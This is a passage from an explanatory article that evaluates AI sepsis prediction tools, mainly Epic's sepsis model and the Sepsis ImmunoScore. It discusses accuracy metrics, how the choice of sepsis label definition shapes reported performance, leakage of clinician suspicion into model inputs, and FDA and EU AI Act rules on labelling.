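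The researchers checked their database queries and sepsis definitions on 35 randomly chosen records. Even if they had found no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly have been as high as 8%. If they drew the records from all encounters, they would have expected about one patient with Sepsis-3 in the sample.

### What one threshold would mean for staff

A hospital that wanted the best balance between sensitivity and specificity for Sepsis-3 would set the alarm at a score of 9 out of 100. At that threshold, the model found 82.4% of cases and flagged 21.2% of all encounters. Only 11.4% of the flagged encounters were Sepsis-3 cases, so staff would have to assess 8.7 patients to find one. Averaged over the study period, the model would have flagged about 250 patients a day across the nine hospitals, of whom about 29 met the definition.

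The median lead time was 3.4 hours, but a quarter of the warnings came less than 0.9 hours before onset. The study dated Sepsis-3 onset from the first culture or antibiotic, so lead time here is the time between the warning and the staff's first step towards treating an infection.

With SEP-1 as the reference definition, the PPV was 6.8% and the median lead time was 4.5 hours. With the Adult Sepsis Event, they were 5.9% and 1.4 hours. The 6.8% must come from a threshold above 9, because about 42,000 encounters reached a score of 9, and 6.8% of them would be more than all the SEP-1 cases in the study. No threshold gave a PPV above 50% under any definition.

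Most published figures use the highest score of a stay, but a clinician sees one score at a time. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared per-patient and per-prediction results for version 2 on 31,951 hospital stays, again with Sepsis-3 labels. The AUROC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction, and the PPV was 14.5% per patient and 4% per prediction. Dutta and colleagues found a much smaller drop in AUROC, from 0.89 to 0.84 for predictions eight hours ahead. The two hospital groups trained and ran the model separately, and the studies may also have matched predictions to onset times differently. A single prediction counts as right only if the labelled onset follows within the chosen period, so per-prediction figures depend more on onset times than per-patient figures do.

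### Predictions made before clinicians act

An alert has little value if it arrives after a doctor has begun treating the patient. When Kamran and colleagues kept only the scores from before the first order for a test or treatment, version 1 of Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.47.

They also repeated the test with one kind of order at a time. The AUROC was 0.61 for scores from before any fluid order, but 0.53 for scores from before a blood culture order. A lactate test was the first order in 47% of the septic stays, ahead of antibiotics (24%) and cultures (20%). Half of the lactate orders came more than 43 minutes before the patient met the sepsis criteria. SEP-1 encourages early orders because it grades hospitals on early treatment. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, who led the work, suspected that some of the model's data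 "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis."

Dutta and colleagues applied the same framework to version 2 and reached a more favourable conclusion. When they kept only scores from before the first order for a blood culture or an intravenous antibiotic, the AUROC fell slightly for SEP-1 and did not fall for Sepsis-3 or the Adult Sepsis Event. They concluded that performance did not degrade significantly under any definition.

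The way the study set onset times weakens this conclusion, because the new analysis had little chance of finding a problem for two of the three definitions. For Sepsis-3, onset was the first culture or antibiotic, so the main analysis already stopped where the new one does. The same is largely true of the Adult Sepsis Event, whose onset was the earliest of the culture, the antibiotic and the organ dysfunction. Only SEP-1 dates onset from signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction without using culture or antibiotic orders, and only SEP-1 showed a decrease.

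Lactate orders make a better test because they aren't used to define the Sepsis-3 onset time. When the researchers kept only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 dropped from 0.89 to 0.75. That is still far above version 1's result, although the two results come from different hospitals and labels as well as different models.

The drop may also overstate how much the model relies on clinicians' suspicion. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises PPV across all levels of sensitivity and tends to be higher when cases are common, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. Both the drop and this rise would occur if the analysis left out most patients who never had a lactate test, because those patients are mostly easy negatives. The paper's main text does not describe which encounters remained.

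### What an alert means when the label is a rule

A score of 9 in Boston means the patient resembles past patients whose records soon met Sepsis-3. Of 1,000 such patients, about 114 would meet Sepsis-3. Some would not have sepsis. If a tenth had no infection, as Verboom's team found among patients treated for one at admission, about 103 would remain. The rule would also miss some septic patients among the other 886, and nobody in this study looked for them. Dutta and colleagues point out that Sepsis-3 was meant to predict which patients with a suspected infection would do badly, not to identify true sepsis with certainty.

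A clinician can combine an alert with what they already think by using its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the result occurs in patients with the condition than in patients without it. At a score of 9, that is 82.4% / 19.3%, or about 4.3. The calculation multiplies odds:

odds after the alert = odds before the alert × likelihood ratio

For a patient at the average risk of 2.9%, the alert raises the probability to 11.4%. If a doctor already puts the probability at 30%, the same alert raises it to about 65%.

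The second calculation is valid only if the alert adds something the doctor did not already know. If the score rose because the doctor had just ordered antibiotics, the doctor's suspicion is counted twice, and the true probability stays nearer 30%. The published figures do not cover this situation because the study excluded all septic patients' scores after onset. A live system keeps producing scores after the first order, and those alerts may look very accurate to staff.

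The timing of the label can also mislead. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centres, who read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. A warning 3.4 hours before such an onset would come later than these clinicians wanted to treat. The gap is probably smaller in Boston, where onset was defined as the first culture or antibiotic. Clinicians may also be quicker to treat in a survey about eight septic patients than on a busy ward where most patients with a fever do not have sepsis.

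The choice of label also affects how a hospital judges whether its alerts have helped. Dutta and colleagues cite a before-and-after study by Cull's team, which used billing codes to identify septic patients and found that the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts from Epic's model. Suppose 20 of 100 coded patients died before the alerts. Afterwards, staff are more watchful and also code 50 patients with milder illness, two of whom die. Mortality among coded patients would fall from 20% to 14.7% (22 of 150), even if the alerts prevented no deaths.

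*FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (Huynh, 2026) reported that Johns Hopkins University credits its own early-warning system with cutting deaths by nearly 20%. That figure also depends on how the university chose the patients it compared. Counting deaths among all patients avoids this problem but makes a real benefit harder to detect, because most patients never have sepsis.

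### A test judged against physicians' verdicts

In April 2024, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by the Chicago company Prenosis, became the first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis to gain FDA authorisation. Clinicians order it when they suspect an infection, whereas Epic's model runs in the background. It places the patient in one of four risk bands. *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* (Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues, November 2024) describes how Prenosis developed and tested the tool. It appears to be the paper that Cheng summarised for physicians in *An artificial intelligence (AI) tool achieved high diagnostic accuracy* (September 2026).

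The test uses up to 22 inputs, including vital signs, routine blood results and two markers of inflammation, CRP and procalcitonin. The developers left out treatments and clinicians' subjective assessments, which are the most direct signs of what a doctor suspects. Every patient in the study had already had a blood culture ordered, so the model could not use that order to tell patients apart.

The developers trained a random forest on 2,366 patients labelled by a program applying Sepsis-3, then tested it on two further groups labelled by physicians. According to Innolitics, which reproduces the regulatory summary, three physicians judged each case without seeing the score. They decided whether the patient had an infection, whether organs were failing, and whether the infection was the cause. A program replaces that last judgement with a time window. Physicians who answered "indeterminate"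 also had to choose between septic and non-septic. The company analysed both the majority verdicts and the cases on which all three agreed.

The AUROC was 0.85 against the program's labels in the training patients, and 0.80 and 0.81 against the physicians' labels in the two test groups. The next table covers the 698 patients in the second test group, whose hospitals supplied no training data.

| Risk band | Patients | Judged septic | Share septic | Likelihood ratio |
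|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 232 | 7 | 3.0% | 0.1 |
| Medium | 157 | 20 | 12.7% | 0.5 |
| High | 276 | 101 | 36.6% | 2.1 |
| Very high | 33 | 23 | 69.7% | 8.3 |

A clinician can take the last row to describe sepsis as physicians judge it from the whole chart. The estimate is rough, because with only 33 patients the true share could be anywhere from 51% to 84%. Physicians also make errors, and requiring them to choose an answer hides some of their doubt.

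Later work suggests that the choice of label made little difference to this test's AUROC. In *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores*, Watson, Updike and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for Prenosis, ran the unchanged test on 6,027 patients with computed Sepsis-3 labels. The AUROC was 0.82, but the share of patients with sepsis was 8% in the lowest band and 84% in the highest, compared with 3.0% and 69.7% under the physicians' labels.

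Most of that difference comes from the share of patients labeled septic, 35.2% against 21.6%. If 21.6% of the patients in the later study had been septic, its likelihood ratios would imply shares of about 4% and 73%. The later group may have been sicker, but the program may also label more patients septic than physicians would. In the 2024 study, the first test group came from two of the hospitals that had supplied training patients. Physicians judged 27.5% of this group septic, while the program had marked 32.2% of the training patients, even though the test patients died more often (8.4% against 6.2%).

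Watson and colleagues also tested for circularity, because their Sepsis-3 labels used the SOFA score and the ImmunoScore shares several of SOFA's inputs. When they replaced the label with billing codes for severe sepsis, SOFA's AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.64, while the ImmunoScore's fell only from 0.82 to 0.80. They conclude that part of SOFA's apparent accuracy came from its use in the label. Billing codes miss many cases, but they are a useful check because they do not use SOFA. The ImmunoScore also predicted death in hospital, which does not depend on a definition of sepsis, with an AUROC of 0.80.

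Checking a test against physicians' labels does not by itself show whether it gives early warning. The main result for the ImmunoScore combines patients who had sepsis when clinicians first assessed them with those who developed it within 24 hours. In the second test group, the AUROC was 0.84 for the 99 patients who already had sepsis and 0.76 for the 52 who developed it later.

Developers can also make physicians' verdicts look more certain by leaving out patients on whom physicians disagree. *Cellular host response sepsis test for risk stratification of patients*, a pooled analysis of another FDA-cleared test, included only the 1,002 patients on whom an independent panel and the hospital's own physician agreed, so the test's accuracy in practice is likely to be lower than reported.

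### What developers must disclose about labels

Three sets of expectations bear on labels. One comes from medical journals, one from the FDA and one from European law.

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a checklist for reporting studies of prediction models, and Dutta and colleagues followed it. Under the checklist, researchers should define the outcome and the period over which the model predicts it, explain how and when they assessed the outcome and why they chose it, and report whether they assessed it in the same way across social groups. If the assessment needs subjective judgement, they should describe the assessors' qualifications and demographic characteristics. They should also report any steps they took to blind the assessment. Because the checklist covers only reporting, a study can meet every item with labels that are often wrong, provided the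 researchers describe how they made them.

When the FDA authorised the ImmunoScore, it set conditions for all software that helps to predict or diagnose sepsis. The order requires developers to test on a representative group of patients, justify their reference standard clinically, and describe in the study protocol how they adjudicated cases. According to Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, the order also restricts clinicians to using such software as an aid, not as the sole basis for deciding whether a patient has sepsis.

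These conditions apply only to software that goes through the FDA. Bhargava and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no other AI tool for sepsis had authorisation, so Epic's model had reached hospitals without this review. By May 2025, 125 health care organisations were using version 1 of the model and 78 were using version 2, according to vendor figures reported by Dutta and colleagues. For those hospitals, local evaluations like the one in Boston are the main protection against a misleading label.

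The FDA's broader draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, published in January 2025, goes into more detail. It recommends that developers explain how they established the reference standard, how uncertain it is and how they handled equivocal cases. If clinicians supplied the labels, it recommends that developers also describe the clinicians' qualifications and how much their answers varied. Unlike the conditions in the sepsis order, the guidance does not bind developers.

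In the European Union, Article 10 of the AI Act sets rules for the data behind high-risk systems, a category that includes many AI medical devices. These rules have not yet taken effect. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

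Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers training, validation and test data, and lists annotation and labelling among the steps that developers must manage. The data must be representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. No test settles a sepsis diagnosis, so regulators will have to decide what counts as an error in a sepsis label. Developers must also state their assumptions about what the data measure. For a Sepsis-3 label, one such assumption is that a patient had an infection if an antibiotic and a culture were ordered close together.
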